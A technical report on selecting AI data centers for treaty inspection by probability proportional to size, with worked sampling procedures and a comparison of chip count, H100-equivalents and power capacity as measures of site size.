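# Selecting AI Data Centers for Inspection with Probability Proportional to Size

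## Declarations, inspections and the violations they look for

Probability-proportional-to-size sampling draws a random sample from a list of unequal items, giving each item a chance of selection proportional to its size. Survey statisticians use it to choose towns or schools. If governments agree to limit or monitor the computing that goes into AI but have too few inspectors to check every site, an inspectorate could use this method to choose which AI data centers to visit. A site with twice as many declared AI chips as another would then have twice the chance of a visit.

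A data center is a building, or part of one, full of computers. The data centers in this report house accelerators, also called chips here, which are specialised processors such as Nvidia's H100 or Google's TPU. Companies use them to train AI models and to run the finished models for users. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips for weeks or months, and the chips are expensive and made by only a handful of firms, so most writers on how to verify compliance with an AI agreement start with the hardware.

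No such inspectorate exists, and neither does the treaty it would serve. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (June 2026), which came out of an arms-control workshop at Uppsala University, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari still treat both as things to create. They set aside whether relations between the United States and China would allow it.

### What a state would declare

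Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), give a detailed draft of a declaration in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. MIRI wants governments to halt progress toward AI systems far more capable than people. The agreement would ban any training run above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP, the individual arithmetic operations a chip performs). So that the ban can be checked, any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, about $500,000 worth in 2025, would have to be in a facility that the state has declared.

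Within 120 days of the agreement's start, each state would hand over a register listing the location, type and quantity of these chips, their serial numbers where available, and how they are connected to one another. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would stay on the register until they had a destruction certificate, so a state could not account for chips it had moved elsewhere by simply saying they had broken. Nuclear safeguards also start with declarations. According to Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), states declare how much nuclear material they hold and where, and inspectors check the declared facilities.

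MIRI's register does not include power capacity, the number of megawatts a site can draw. A state could still declare it, and outsiders may be able to check it without opening a server. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest converting the energy that reaches a data center into a rough estimate of its computing, but warn that such coarse measurements may catch only large violations. Either the number of accelerators or the number of megawatts can serve as a site's declared size.

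Suppose a state declares ten sites with 400, 200, 100, 100, 50, 50, 25, 25, 25 and 25 thousand accelerators, a million in all, and the inspectorate can make two visits per round.

### What an inspector does on site

The proposal to inspect AI chips at random goes back to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), whose title refers to a DeepMind language model. In Shavit's scheme, an inspector asks to see a chip drawn at random from the owner's stock and first confirms that its serial number matches, which also shows that the owner has not secretly resold it.

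The inspector next checks the chip's activity log. In Shavit's design, the chip's built-in software saves a fingerprint of the model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) in its memory at random moments. The owner must produce training records that account for each fingerprint, and those records show whether the run broke the rules. Finally, the inspector looks for physical tampering with the logging mechanism. This last step matters a great deal, because a state with unlimited access to a chip can probably defeat its electronic protections, but most ways of doing so leave damage that is very hard to hide. An owner that wants to keep foreigners out of the building can ship the sampled chips to a neutral site with the storage drives removed.

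Wasil and colleagues add checks on the site as a whole. Inspectors would compare its total computing power with an agreed limit, compare its chip models with an approved list, and review the records of large training runs. MIRI's March 2026 *Summary* of its verification research also describes inspectors installing cameras to monitor the site after the inspection.

An inspector today could count chips, read serial numbers and look for tampering, but would learn much less about what the chips had been doing. Wasil and colleagues think that a visit could probably detect a forbidden training run only if the chips keep some kind of activity log. Shavit concedes that many of the hundreds of thousands of chips already sold in 2023 lacked the security features that the scheme needs.

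### Why inspectors cannot go everywhere

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) cites an estimate of tens of thousands of data centers worldwide. Only a small fraction of them are likely to hold AI chips. But MIRI's threshold of 16 H100s is low enough that three eight-chip servers in one building would cross it, so the list would presumably include universities and mid-sized firms as well as the largest companies.

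Thorough inspections also take a lot of labor. Shavit guesses that one inspector could verify at least 1,000 chips a year. At 1,000 a year, checking every chip at the largest site in the example would take 400 inspectors a full year. Sampling would require far fewer inspectors. Shavit estimates that about 232 could sample enough of a world stock of ten million chips to have a 90 percent chance of catching a training run of about 10²⁵ FLOP within 30 days of its end. For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, had 280 active inspectors in 2021. The number needed depends heavily on what counts as a violation: MIRI's limit is ten times lower, which by Shavit's calculation would require roughly ten times as many inspectors.

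Recruiting inspectors could be hard. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that IAEA and chemical-weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on the most advanced AI earn $500,000 to $3 million.

### Four kinds of violation

Missing chips are accelerators that are declared at a site but are not there. Suppose one of the sites with 100,000 declared chips holds only 99,000 because the state has moved the rest. An inspector who draws 300 serial numbers at random from the site's register and asks to see each chip has about a 95 percent chance of asking for at least one that is missing.

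Hidden chips are accelerators that are present at a declared site but left out of its declaration. An inspector cannot find them by sampling serial numbers from the register, because their numbers are not on it. Instead, the inspector has to pick racks on the floor, read the serial numbers of the chips in them and check whether each is in the register, which requires access to every room. Hiding chips also reduces the site's declared size, and so its chance of being inspected when sites are drawn with probability proportional to size.

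A state can misuse declared chips by doing forbidden work on some of them, such as a banned training run. Every accelerator is still where the state said it would be, so the count matches the declaration. Only logs, training records or similar evidence can reveal the misuse.

Misuse doesn't need a big site either. If the chips in the example are H100s, then by Shavit's figures, which assume perfect efficiency, one of the 25,000-chip sites could finish a run at MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about half a day, and a run of 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in about two months. But a run of around 10²⁸ FLOP would need more than 400,000 H100s for a whole year, which is more than the largest site has. How well a site's size tracks the harm it could do therefore depends a lot on where the agreement sets its limit.

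Undeclared sites are data centers that the state has left off the list it declares. A draw from that list can never pick one, whether the draw favours large sites or treats all sites alike, and adding visits does not change that.

Wasil and colleagues list satellite and infrared images, power-grid data, customs and financial records, and whistleblowers as ways to find undeclared sites. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues think that intelligence services could probably locate sites with computing power equivalent to about 10,000 H100s or more, and that finding sites below 100 may be quite difficult. *Article X* of a draft treaty on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* provides for a challenge inspection, a visit to a suspected site, when such sources produce credible information. Andersson Sundén and colleagues doubt that states would use this right much in important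 cases, because they have historically not invoked it against violators backed by a great power.

Visits to declared sites can still hint at undeclared ones. An undeclared site needs accelerators, and if the state takes them from declared sites, inspectors can find them missing there. These visits would not reveal accelerators bought without a record, which is one reason Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory onward than search for secret buildings.

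Others classify violations differently. Wasil and colleagues separate unauthorized training from unauthorized data centers. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, separate a state's declared uses of computing, where verifiers must check that the declarations are honest, from its undeclared uses at known or hidden data centers. The four-way split is more useful for choosing sites because a visit has a different chance of exposing each type of violation.

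### What the proposals say about choosing sites

Several of these proposals describe inspections in some detail, but none of the schemes in Shavit, Wasil and colleagues, Scher and Thiergart, MIRI's drafts or the Uppsala piece makes a site's chance of inspection depend on its size.

Shavit's scheme unintentionally comes close to sampling sites in proportion to size. It draws chips rather than buildings, and each chip in an owner's stock has the same chance of selection, so a site with ten times the chips gets on average ten times the picks. This reduces the number of chips to inspect, but not the number of sites to visit. The sampling rate for the world stock is about 2.3 percent of chips a year. In the ten-site example, even a 25,000-chip site would have about 580 chips drawn each year, so inspectors would have to visit every site, or every site would have to send chips out.

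In Scher and Thiergart's scheme for locating chips, states report which data centers house them, and inspectors visit and look for a random sample of the chips they expect to find. The scheme doesn't specify which data center to visit first. For detecting large training runs, Scher and Thiergart consider setting aside sites with only a few chips, but mostly decide against it. Distributed training, which splits one run across several sites, might let a number of sites with around 5,000 chips each do together what now takes one very large site. MIRI's *Summary* makes the related point that watching the large data centers gives a cheater a reason to spread the work over many small ones. This objection is strongest against a rule that ignores small sites completely, but it also applies to some extent to a draw by size, which visits small sites less often.

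Wasil and colleagues distinguish between periodic inspections, continuous monitoring with inspectors always present, and challenge inspections at short notice. They do not say how an inspectorate would choose sites for periodic inspections.

MIRI proposes monitoring every declared cluster instead of choosing which to inspect. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the full text on the book's website, would have states accept continuous on-site verification at each one. Methods could include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and re-running declared work elsewhere to check that the results match. The newer agreement text by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues adds a duty not to spread chips over too many sites to monitor, and its technical body could order a state to consolidate further. If states accepted these terms and kept to them, there would be little need to select sites at random.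 The terms are demanding, though, and even willing states might first have to build new data centers to house the consolidated chips.

MIRI's drafts do use size for other purposes. The annotated treaty suggests closer monitoring for large data centers that companies once used to train the most advanced models, and less invasive methods for military and intelligence sites. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues also suggest a phased start, in which sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents come under the rules in the first 10 days and those above 10,000 in the following 30. Size here determines only the deadline for declaring and centralizing the sites.

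Baker and colleagues focus on checking what the chips compute. They describe six layers of checks, including security features inside the chips, devices that tap the traffic between chips, and whistleblower programs. If the technical layers worked, inspectors would have less to find out in person. But Baker and colleagues say it will probably be possible to get around those technical layers until research progresses substantially.

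The Uppsala piece comes closest to a size rule. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a future regime that relies mainly on remote monitoring, using power-grid data, chip-export records and cloud-usage patterns. Inspectors would go on site after an anomaly, at a state's request, or for "routine visits to top-tier facilities". The piece does not say whether inspectors would visit every top-tier facility, or whether the tier depends on chip numbers, power or a site's past activity. A state that knew the cutoff could put forbidden work in a facility below it, which would get no routine visits.

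## How a draw in proportion to size is carried out

Survey statisticians worked out in the 1940s how to tie a unit's chance of selection to its size. If an inspectorate can make n visits in a round, a site has x declared accelerators, and all declared sites together have X, the site's selection probability is n·x/X. In the ten-site example, n is 2 and X is a million, so a site with 100,000 accelerators has a probability of 2 × 100,000 / 1,000,000, or 0.2. The sites' probabilities add up to n.

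*Sampling with Unequal Probabilities* (Berger and Tillé, 2009) credits Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz with first suggesting unequal chances of selection, in 1943. Their method could select the same unit more than once. *A Comparison of Lahiri and Sieve Sampling with Traditional MUS Methods* (Horgan, 1998), a study of how auditors pick accounts to check, traces systematic selection to William Madow in 1949. Most statistical offices now find this method the simplest.

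Surveyors draw in proportion to size because it can make their estimates of totals much more precise when size is closely related to what they are measuring. Other probabilities are sometimes better even for surveyors, and Hansen and Hurwitz's *On the Determination of Optimum Probabilities in Sampling* (1949) looks for those that give the most precise estimate at a fixed cost. An inspectorate mostly wants to find violations, not estimate totals, so it needs a separate argument for drawing in proportion to size, but it can use the surveyors' drawing methods unchanged.

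### Drawing two of the ten sites

The sites are labeled A to J, from largest to smallest. Under the rule, A (400,000 accelerators) has a selection probability of 0.8 and B (200,000) has 0.4. C and D (100,000 each) each have 0.2, E and F (50,000 each) each have 0.1, and G, H, I and J (25,000 each) each have 0.05. Equal-chance selection would give every site 0.2, so proportional selection makes a visit to A four times as likely and a visit to G a quarter as likely, while the probabilities for C and D stay the same.

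Knowing these probabilities is not enough to choose the sites. The inspectorate also needs a procedure that produces exactly two different sites and gives each one its proper chance. Van Berkel and Vondenhoff (2026), in *Exact and approximation formulas for second-order inclusion probabilities in randomized systematic sampling*, describe the standard one, which they take from Hartley and Rao (1962), in *Sampling with Unequal Probabilities and without Replacement*. The inspectorate shuffles the list of sites and writes a running total of declared accelerators beside each. One shuffle might give this:

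| Site | Declared accelerators | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| E | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| G | 25,000 | 75,000 |
| B | 200,000 | 275,000 |
| C | 100,000 | 375,000 |
| H | 25,000 | 400,000 |
| A | 400,000 | 800,000 |
| J | 25,000 | 825,000 |
| D | 100,000 | 925,000 |
| F | 50,000 | 975,000 |
| I | 25,000 | 1,000,000 |

It then divides X by n to get a step, here 500,000, and draws a random starting number between 1 and 500,000. If the number is 137,000, it falls in B's stretch of the list, between 75,000 and 275,000, so inspectors visit B. Adding the step gives 637,000, which falls in A's stretch, so they also visit A. If the starting number were 330,000, they would instead visit C and, after adding the step to get 830,000, D.

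Each site's chance of selection is proportional to its declared size because its stretch of the list is as long as that size and the picks are exactly one step apart. A stretch of length x contains a pick for x of the X/n possible starting numbers, so its chance of selection is n·x/X. In the shuffle above, site A's stretch runs from 400,000 to 800,000. The first pick lands there if the starting number is above 400,000, and the second lands there if the starting number is 300,000 or less. Together, these cases cover 400,000 of the 500,000 possible starting numbers, a chance of 0.8.

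The shuffle does not change these probabilities, but it affects which sites can be drawn together. If the inspectorate always listed the sites from largest to smallest, only nine of the 45 possible pairs could occur, all of them including A or B. A state that saw inspectors arrive at C would know that the other visit was to A and that the remaining eight sites would not be inspected until the next round. With a new shuffle each round, kept secret until the visits are over, any two sites can be drawn together. The inspectorate could then publish the order and the starting number so that the state could redo the arithmetic and check that nobody had singled it out.

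Horgan describes a variant called cell sampling, which draws a fresh random number within each step instead of adding a fixed amount, so one pick no longer determines the next. But a site whose stretch crosses from one step into the next can be picked twice. In the shuffle above, this would happen to A in 12 percent of rounds, and the inspectorate would lose a visit each time.

### What goes wrong with simpler draws

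Hansen and Hurwitz's original method, drawing with replacement, is easier to explain. The inspectorate makes two independent draws, and in each draw a site's chance of selection is its share of the total, x/X. Site A has a 0.4 chance each time. It is selected 0.8 times per round on average, as it should be, but sometimes both draws select it, so its chance of at least one visit is only 0.64. Both draws select the same site in about 23 percent of rounds.

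Auditors who pick accounts in proportion to book value also lose checks when the same account is drawn more than once. Horgan simulated 1,000 samples of 100 draws each from a list of 586 real customer accounts. When accounts could be drawn repeatedly, the samples covered 81 different accounts on average and never more than 90.

A natural repair is to draw one site, take it off the list, and draw the next from the remaining sites. This always gives two different sites, but their probabilities are no longer proportional to size. Site A still has a 0.4 chance in the first draw. To reach 0.8 overall, it would need a two-in-three chance in the second draw whenever the first missed it. Removing one of the smaller sites raises its chance only to about 0.45 on average, so its overall chance is 0.67. Site G benefits when the first draw removes A, because its share of what is left rises from 2.5 percent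 to 4.2 percent. The largest site should be 16 times as likely to receive a visit as the smallest, but under this method it is less than 12 times as likely.

| Declared accelerators | Equal-chance | Proportional (systematic) | One at a time, no repeats | Independent draws, at least one visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 (A) | 0.200 | 0.800 | 0.672 | 0.640 |
| 200,000 (B) | 0.200 | 0.400 | 0.419 | 0.360 |
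| 100,000 (C, D) | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.224 | 0.190 |
| 50,000 (E, F) | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.115 | 0.098 |
| 25,000 (G to J) | 0.200 | 0.050 | 0.058 | 0.049 |

Yu (2010), in *On the inclusion probabilities in some unequal probability sampling plans without replacement*, proves that drawing one unit at a time always makes the probabilities more even than the sizes, and that they get more even as one draws more units. Yu also covers restarting the whole draw whenever the same unit comes up twice, which distorts the probabilities further. In the ten-site example, restarting would lower A's probability to 0.62.

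This mistake is easy to make because the standard sampling function in R, a widely used statistics language, draws units one at a time. The blog post *Sampling without replacement with unequal probabilities* (2024) records its author's surprise at learning this. Another post, *A Note on R Function base::sample()*, quotes Tillé, who calls the method false and regrets that R uses it. An inspectorate that used this function on its list of sites would visit its largest sites less often than its own rules required, and the output would not show the error.

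Drawing sites one at a time can work if the inspectorate adjusts the first draw. Berger and Tillé describe a scheme for two visits that Kenneth Brewer proposed in 1963. A site's chance in the first draw is proportional to π(2 − π)/(1 − π), where π is its intended overall probability of selection. The second draw selects among the remaining sites in ordinary proportion to size. For site A, this raises the first-draw chance from 0.4 to about 0.63, and the second draw adds the remaining 0.17. Berger and Tillé count more than 50 such algorithms, many of them hard to carry out by hand, which is a fair argument for the systematic method.

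In Poisson sampling, the inspectorate decides on each site separately, as if by tossing a coin weighted to that site's probability. No site can be chosen twice and every probability is exact, but the number of visits varies. In the ten-site example, the inspectorate would make exactly two visits in only 37 percent of rounds. It would make none in 5 percent and need three or more in 29 percent, which it might not have the staff for. Berger and Tillé say that surveyors rarely use the method for this reason. Horgan tried a version of it on the same 586 accounts, with a target of 30, and got samples of 16 to 45 accounts.

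Skalnes and Oberst (2026), in *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference*, address the same problem in machine learning, where researchers with a fixed budget choose which data to have people label. They repeat the Poisson draw until it gives exactly the right number. Simply repeating it would distort the probabilities again, this time in favor of the large sites, raising A from 0.8 to 0.87 and lowering G from 0.05 to 0.04. So they first use an algorithm from 1994 to adjust the coin weights so that the repeated draw gives the intended probabilities. A computer can do this almost instantly for ten sites, but the method has a disadvantage for an inspectorate because a diplomat could not work through it by hand.

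### Sites too large for the rule

The formula n·x/X can give a number above one. If the inspectorate in the example had three visits instead of two, site A's figure would be 3 × 400,000 / 1,000,000, or 1.2. Systematic selection would still run, but its step would be about 333,000, shorter than A's stretch of the list. It would always select A at least once, and in one round out of five it would select A twice. SAS, which makes statistical software, warns that such repeats can happen in its guide to *PPS Systematic Sampling*.

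Berger and Tillé give the usual solution. The inspectorate sets A's probability to one, takes A off the list, and applies the rule again to the other nine sites with the remaining visits. Two visits remain for 600,000 accelerators, so B's probability becomes 2 × 200,000 / 600,000, or 0.67. C and D have 0.33 each, E and F have 0.17 each, and the four smallest sites have 0.083 each. The ten probabilities add up to three. Each of the nine sites has a somewhat higher probability than the formula first gave it (B had 0.6), because they share the 0.2 by which A's first value exceeded one.

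Site A is now a certainty site, visited in every round. SAS calls this step certainty selection in *PPS Sampling without Replacement*. The step may need repeating. For example, with four visits, B's selection probability is 0.8 in the first calculation, but once A is removed, three visits remain for 600,000 accelerators and B's probability rises to exactly one. C and D then have probabilities of 0.5 each.

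Certainty sites would probably be common in practice. Any site with more than 1/n of the declared total becomes one. A country that puts most of its accelerators into a few very large data centers would therefore have several, and the random draw would choose only among the rest.

### Choosing the chips at each site

Inspectors cannot check every chip at a site, so they draw a second sample there. The simplest rule is to check the same number of chips, m, at every site they visit. For a chip at a site with x accelerators, the chance that inspectors visit the site is n·x/X, and the chance that they then pick that chip is m/x. Multiplying the two cancels the x and leaves n·m/X, so every declared chip in the country has the same chance of being checked.

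With two visits and m = 100, that chance is 200 in a million, or one in 5,000. If sites were instead selected with equal chance, with the same 100 checks per site, a chip at a 25,000-chip site would have a chance of 0.2 × 100/25,000, or one in 1,250. A chip at the 400,000-chip site would have a chance of one in 20,000, making it 16 times less likely to be checked. A state that wanted to remove a few hundred chips could see from these numbers that it would do best to take them from the largest site.

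Equal-chance selection can also give every chip the same chance, if inspectors check a fixed share of the chips at each site. Checking one chip in a thousand would again give each chip a one in 5,000 chance overall. But the number of checks would then depend on which sites were drawn. Two of the smallest sites would need 50 checks and A and B would need 600, while two visits under the proportional rule always need 200. Montaquila and Kalton, in *Sampling from Finite Populations*, give this lack of control over the sample size as a main reason why surveyors prefer to draw clusters, such as towns or schools, in proportion to size. The same reason would apply to an inspectorate that has to book flights and staff in advance.

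Inspectors need to check slightly more chips at a certainty site to give every chip the same chance of being checked. In the example with three visits, each chip at the nine other sites has a chance of 2 × 100 / 600,000, or one in 3,000. If inspectors checked only 100 chips at A, which they always visit, each chip there would have a chance of one in 4,000. Checking about 133 chips at A raises that chance to one in 3,000.

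All of this assumes that the declared sizes are right. Montaquila and Kalton note that surveyors rarely know the exact size of a cluster either, and use estimates. Surveyors usually get their estimates from a census, while an inspectorate would get them from the state it was inspecting.

Since the inspectorate knows each site's selection probability, it can also estimate the number of chips missing nationally by dividing the number missing at a visited site by that site's probability. For example, 500 chips missing at C would count as 2,500 nationally. Berger and Tillé confirm that such estimates are right on average so long as every site has some chance of a visit. A single round can still mislead badly, because the same 500 missing at G would count as 10,000. Berger and Tillé retell a joke by the statistician Debabrata Basu about a circus owner who wants to estimate the total weight of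 50 elephants by weighing one. Dumbo, an elephant of average weight, has a 99 percent chance of being chosen. When he is chosen, the formula puts the weight of the whole herd at 100/99 of his own. The estimate is so far off because the elephants' chances had little to do with their weights. The number of missing chips may likewise have little to do with a site's size, and two visits are far too few to average out the resulting errors.

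### Shavit's formula for the number of chips

The rule so far leaves open how large m should be. Shavit's 2023 paper has a formula for the total number of chips to sample, which depends on how large a training run the inspectorate wants to catch. It treats all of an owner's chips as one pool. Slightly rearranged, it is:

s ≥ (Tₘ / T) × log(1 − p) / log(1 − q), where q = (H / aTC) × (1 − e^(−f·Tₘ))

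Here s is the number of chips to inspect in each monitoring period, and Tₘ is the length of that period in days. The inspectorate picks p, the probability with which it wants to catch a forbidden run. H is the size of the run in FLOP, a is the FLOP one chip can do in a day, T is the length of the run in days, and C is the number of chips in the pool. The average number of model fingerprints a chip saves per day is f.

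The quantity q is the chance that one randomly drawn chip reveals the run, and it is the product of two probabilities. The run needs at least H/(aT) of the C chips, so the chance of drawing one that took part is at least H/(aTC). The second bracket is the chance that such a chip saved at least one fingerprint during the period. All s draws fail with probability (1 − q)ˢ, and taking logarithms gives the s needed to bring this below 1 − p. The factor Tₘ/T accounts for a long run lasting through several monitoring periods, with the inspectorate drawing a new sample in each.

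Shavit works this out for several models, including PaLM, a Google language model whose training took 2.56 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A run of that size needs about 82 H100s for a year at perfect efficiency. Shavit sets p at 90 percent, the monitoring period at 30 days and f at one fingerprint every ten days. Each year, an owner of 1,000 chips would then have to submit 29 for inspection, an owner of 100,000 about 2,980, and an owner of ten million about 299,000. For the larger owners, that is about 3 percent of their chips. These 2023 estimates assume a chip of that time. Faster chips raise the numbers because fewer of them can finish the same run.

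Using fewer chips for longer makes each draw less likely to hit one, but Shavit finds that this lowers the chance of detection by less than 5 percent, because the run lasts through more rounds of sampling. Using more chips for a shorter time makes detection more likely. A fingerprint from the first H FLOP does not prove a violation, because the owner could have stopped there, so Shavit's 90 percent chance of detection applies only to runs of at least 2H. To cover every run above its limit, an inspectorate would have to put a smaller H into the formula and sample correspondingly more chips.

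In the ten-site example, with its million chips, the formula requires checking about 2,450 chips every 30 days to catch a run the size of PaLM's. Two visits a month with about 1,225 checks at each would supply that many, and by the cancellation above every chip would have the same chance of being checked as in Shavit's pool. But this would not guarantee a 90 percent chance of catching the run, because Shavit's draws are independent, whereas chips drawn at the same site come as a group. Inspectors have a 0.05 chance of visiting G in any month, and so a 46 percent chance of visiting it at least once in twelve months. If all 82 chips of the forbidden run were there, the chance of catching it could not exceed 46 percent, even if inspectors checked every chip in the building. Montaquila and Kalton describe the survey version of this problem, in which units in the same cluster tend to be alike,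 so a sample from a few clusters is less informative than one of the same size spread over the whole population. For a run concentrated at one small site, extra checks per visit soon stop helping, and the inspectorate would have to visit more sites.

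## Accelerator count or power capacity as the measure of size

The rule n·x/X works with any measure of size, but each site's chance of inspection depends on which measure the agreement uses, and one site can have several correct sizes. For example, when the first cluster of chips at Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's data center in Memphis, came online around October 2025, a company filing listed about 110,000 processors and 210 megawatts (MW). Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* puts the same cluster at 239 MW, with the computing power of 278,000 H100s. Epoch is a research institute that estimates the size of data centers from satellite images, permits and company statements. The cluster would need about 335 MW with cooling included, at the ratio Epoch assumes for most companies.

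### Five ways to measure a site

The number of accelerators is the simplest measure, and MIRI's register would already contain it. Counting them still requires a rule for what qualifies as an accelerator. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) used a list of known chips and, for any chip not on it, looked for features such as high-bandwidth memory and units dedicated to multiplying matrices.

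An accelerator count needs a rule for what counts as one accelerator. Nvidia's GB200 "superchip" contains two B200 GPUs, so the 110,000 GB200 processors in the Colossus 2 filing could mean 110,000 accelerators or 220,000. Epoch AI's estimate of 278,000 H100 equivalents fits only the lower number, and its *Methodology* notes that industry sources usually mean single GPUs in such figures. A state that counted superchips at one site and GPUs at the others would accidentally halve that site's declared size. Even a careful count does not reflect how fast the chips are.

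H100-equivalents (H100e) correct for speed. They are the number of H100s that would match the site's peak performance:

H100e = accelerators × operations per second of one accelerator / (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

The last number is the H100's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. Nvidia's specification gives 3.958 × 10¹⁵, but that figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut for data with many zeros, so Epoch halves it. Epoch takes the speeds of other chips from their makers' data sheets in the same way.

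An agreement would have to specify the number format, because the speed ratio between two chips can change with the format. Pilz and colleagues rank machines by 16-bit performance, and an H100 performs about half as many operations per second in 16-bit as in 8-bit. They warn that theoretical performance does not necessarily correspond to usefulness for large training runs. The formula leaves out memory and the speed of the links between chips.

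IT power is the electrical capacity, in megawatts, that a site's accelerators, servers, storage and network equipment need. When Epoch AI knows a site's chips, it multiplies their number by the server power per chip and then by 1.14 to account for storage and network equipment. IT power excludes cooling and does not measure how much computing each megawatt supports. Average consumption is typically 60 to 80 percent of capacity, according to Epoch AI.

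Total facility power is IT power plus cooling and other overheads. Epoch AI multiplies IT power by 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and by 1.4 for others, unless it has better evidence. Two sites with identical chips could therefore differ by a sixth in total facility power because one has less efficient cooling. Companies often do not say which kind of power they mean. OpenAI gave its computing capacity in gigawatts, an estimated 1.9 at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* treats this as "most likely" IT power. If it were total facility power, the IT power would be only about 1.4 to 1.6 gigawatts.

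Grid-connection capacity is the most power a site may draw from the public grid. It is an attractive measure because utilities would have it on record, but it excludes any power the site generates itself. SpaceXAI installed gas turbines across the state border in Mississippi to get Colossus 2 running quickly. Cleanview, a market-intelligence firm, counted 59 turbines there in satellite images from May 2026, and SpaceXAI said that its data centers "cannot currently function" without them. Sampling by grid-connection capacity could therefore give Colossus 2, one of the world's largest AI data centers, a small chance of inspection.

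### Two sites with the same power

Accelerator count and power capacity give the same relative sizes as long as all sites hold the same chips and have the same cooling. Globaia (2026), which republishes Epoch's dataset, lists a Microsoft building in San Antonio with 32,407 H100s and 47 MW of IT power, or about 1.45 kilowatts per chip. If all ten sites held H100s and drew power at that rate, Sites C and D, with 100,000 chips each, would each need about 145 MW.

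Now suppose that the state refits D with B300s, a newer Nvidia chip, and adds no power. Meta's site in Sarpy County, Nebraska, has 36,300 B300s on 80 MW, about 2.2 kilowatts per chip, and Epoch rates each B300 at about 2.5 H100s. D's 145 MW would support about 66,000 B300s, which together match about 167,000 H100s. With two visits per round, the choice of measure changes D's chance by more than a factor of two:

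| Measure of size | Size of C | Size of D | C's chance | D's chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 100,000 | 66,000 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| IT power | 145 MW | 145 MW | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| H100-equivalents | 100,000 | 167,000 | 0.19 | 0.31 |

If the inspectorate selects sites by accelerator count, the refit makes D a third less likely to be inspected, even though D can now do two-thirds more computing.

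Real lists have wider gaps than this. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* listed Meta's site at Los Lunas, New Mexico, and Envision's site at Ulanqab, China, at 118 MW each, but with 134,000 H100e at Los Lunas and 48,000 at Ulanqab. Older chips and chips made for other purposes widen the gap further. The next table shows each site's chance of selection if an inspectorate had to pick one of four sites from Globaia's copy of the data. The figures are approximate because Epoch often has to infer which chips a site holds from who bought what.

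| Site | Accelerators | H100e | IT power | Chance by count | Chance by H100e | Chance by power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Papillion, US | 447,000 | 101,000 | 237 MW | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Alibaba Zhangbei, China | 213,000 | 32,000 | 169 MW | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| Meta Gallatin, US | 39,000 | 100,000 | 87 MW | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| CoreWeave Dalton, US | 13,000 | 32,000 | 28 MW | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.05 |

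Papillion and Gallatin have almost the same computing power, but if inspectors chose sites with probability proportional to accelerator count, they would visit Papillion, which has older Google chips, eleven times as often. Zhangbei also uses a slower chip, Nvidia's H20, which was made for the Chinese market.

The choice of measure could therefore become a negotiating issue. If one draw covered all states, a country with many slow chips would expect fewer visits under H100e than under a chip count. If each country had its own quota of visits, the measure would only affect how those visits were distributed among its data centers, so governments would have less reason to dispute it.

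### Which measure suits which violation

Chip count is the natural measure of size for detecting missing chips, because it gives every declared chip the same chance of being checked. But when chips differ in speed, a state that wants computing power for a secret site will take the fast ones. About 395 B300s from D would give it as much computing power as 1,000 H100s from C, and a smaller theft is harder to find.

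Drawing data centers in proportion to H100e corrects for this. With 100 checks per visit, a chip at D would have about a one in 2,100 chance of being checked and a chip at C about one in 5,300, so a chip's chance is proportional to its speed. The accelerator count is enough if the purpose is to keep the register accurate, or if the chips are all alike. If the concern is how the missing chips could be used elsewhere, H100e is probably better even for this violation.

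For a banned training run, H100e is a better measure of size than accelerator count or power capacity. An operator at D could finish a given run in about 60 percent of the time it would take at C, if both sites ran at the same fraction of their peak speed. Inspectors could not tell this from the count or the power. A state that lists its chips by model, as MIRI's register requires, has already given the inspectorate everything it needs to compute H100e. The main objection is that the ranking is based on peak 8-bit arithmetic, which suits training. Epoch notes that companies are more likely to use shorter formats when running finished models, so a rule about deployment might need a different conversion.

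Power is the best measure if outsiders must be able to estimate a site's size without the state's help. Epoch estimates power mostly by identifying the cooling equipment in satellite images, and it says that about 80 percent of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Computing capacity is harder to estimate. In November 2026, Epoch cut its figure for Huawei's site at Wuhu, China, from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e after changing its view of which chips were there, while its power estimate changed only from 199 to 197 MW.

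Power capacity has another advantage when a site hides chips. Leaving chips off the register lowers the site's accelerator count, but the site still needs electricity and cooling for them, so an accurate power figure would not fall. This is a weakness when chips go missing, because a site can lose thousands of them with no change in its power capacity.

### Honest mistakes in declared size

A state can declare the wrong sizes by mistake. An error that scales every site's size by the same factor doesn't affect the draw, because selection probabilities depend only on each site's share of the total. For example, a state could report total facility power instead of IT power without changing any probability, if the ratio between the two were the same at every site. If the ratio varied between sites, the probabilities would be wrong.

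Companies build large data centers in phases. Colossus 2 had 239 MW of IT power in October 2025, 490 MW in April 2026 and 946 MW in June. Epoch's list from late November gives 1,246 MW, and its profile of the site projected 1,531 MW for early 2027. A declaration could give any of these figures, depending on its date and on whether the person completing it reported current or planned capacity.

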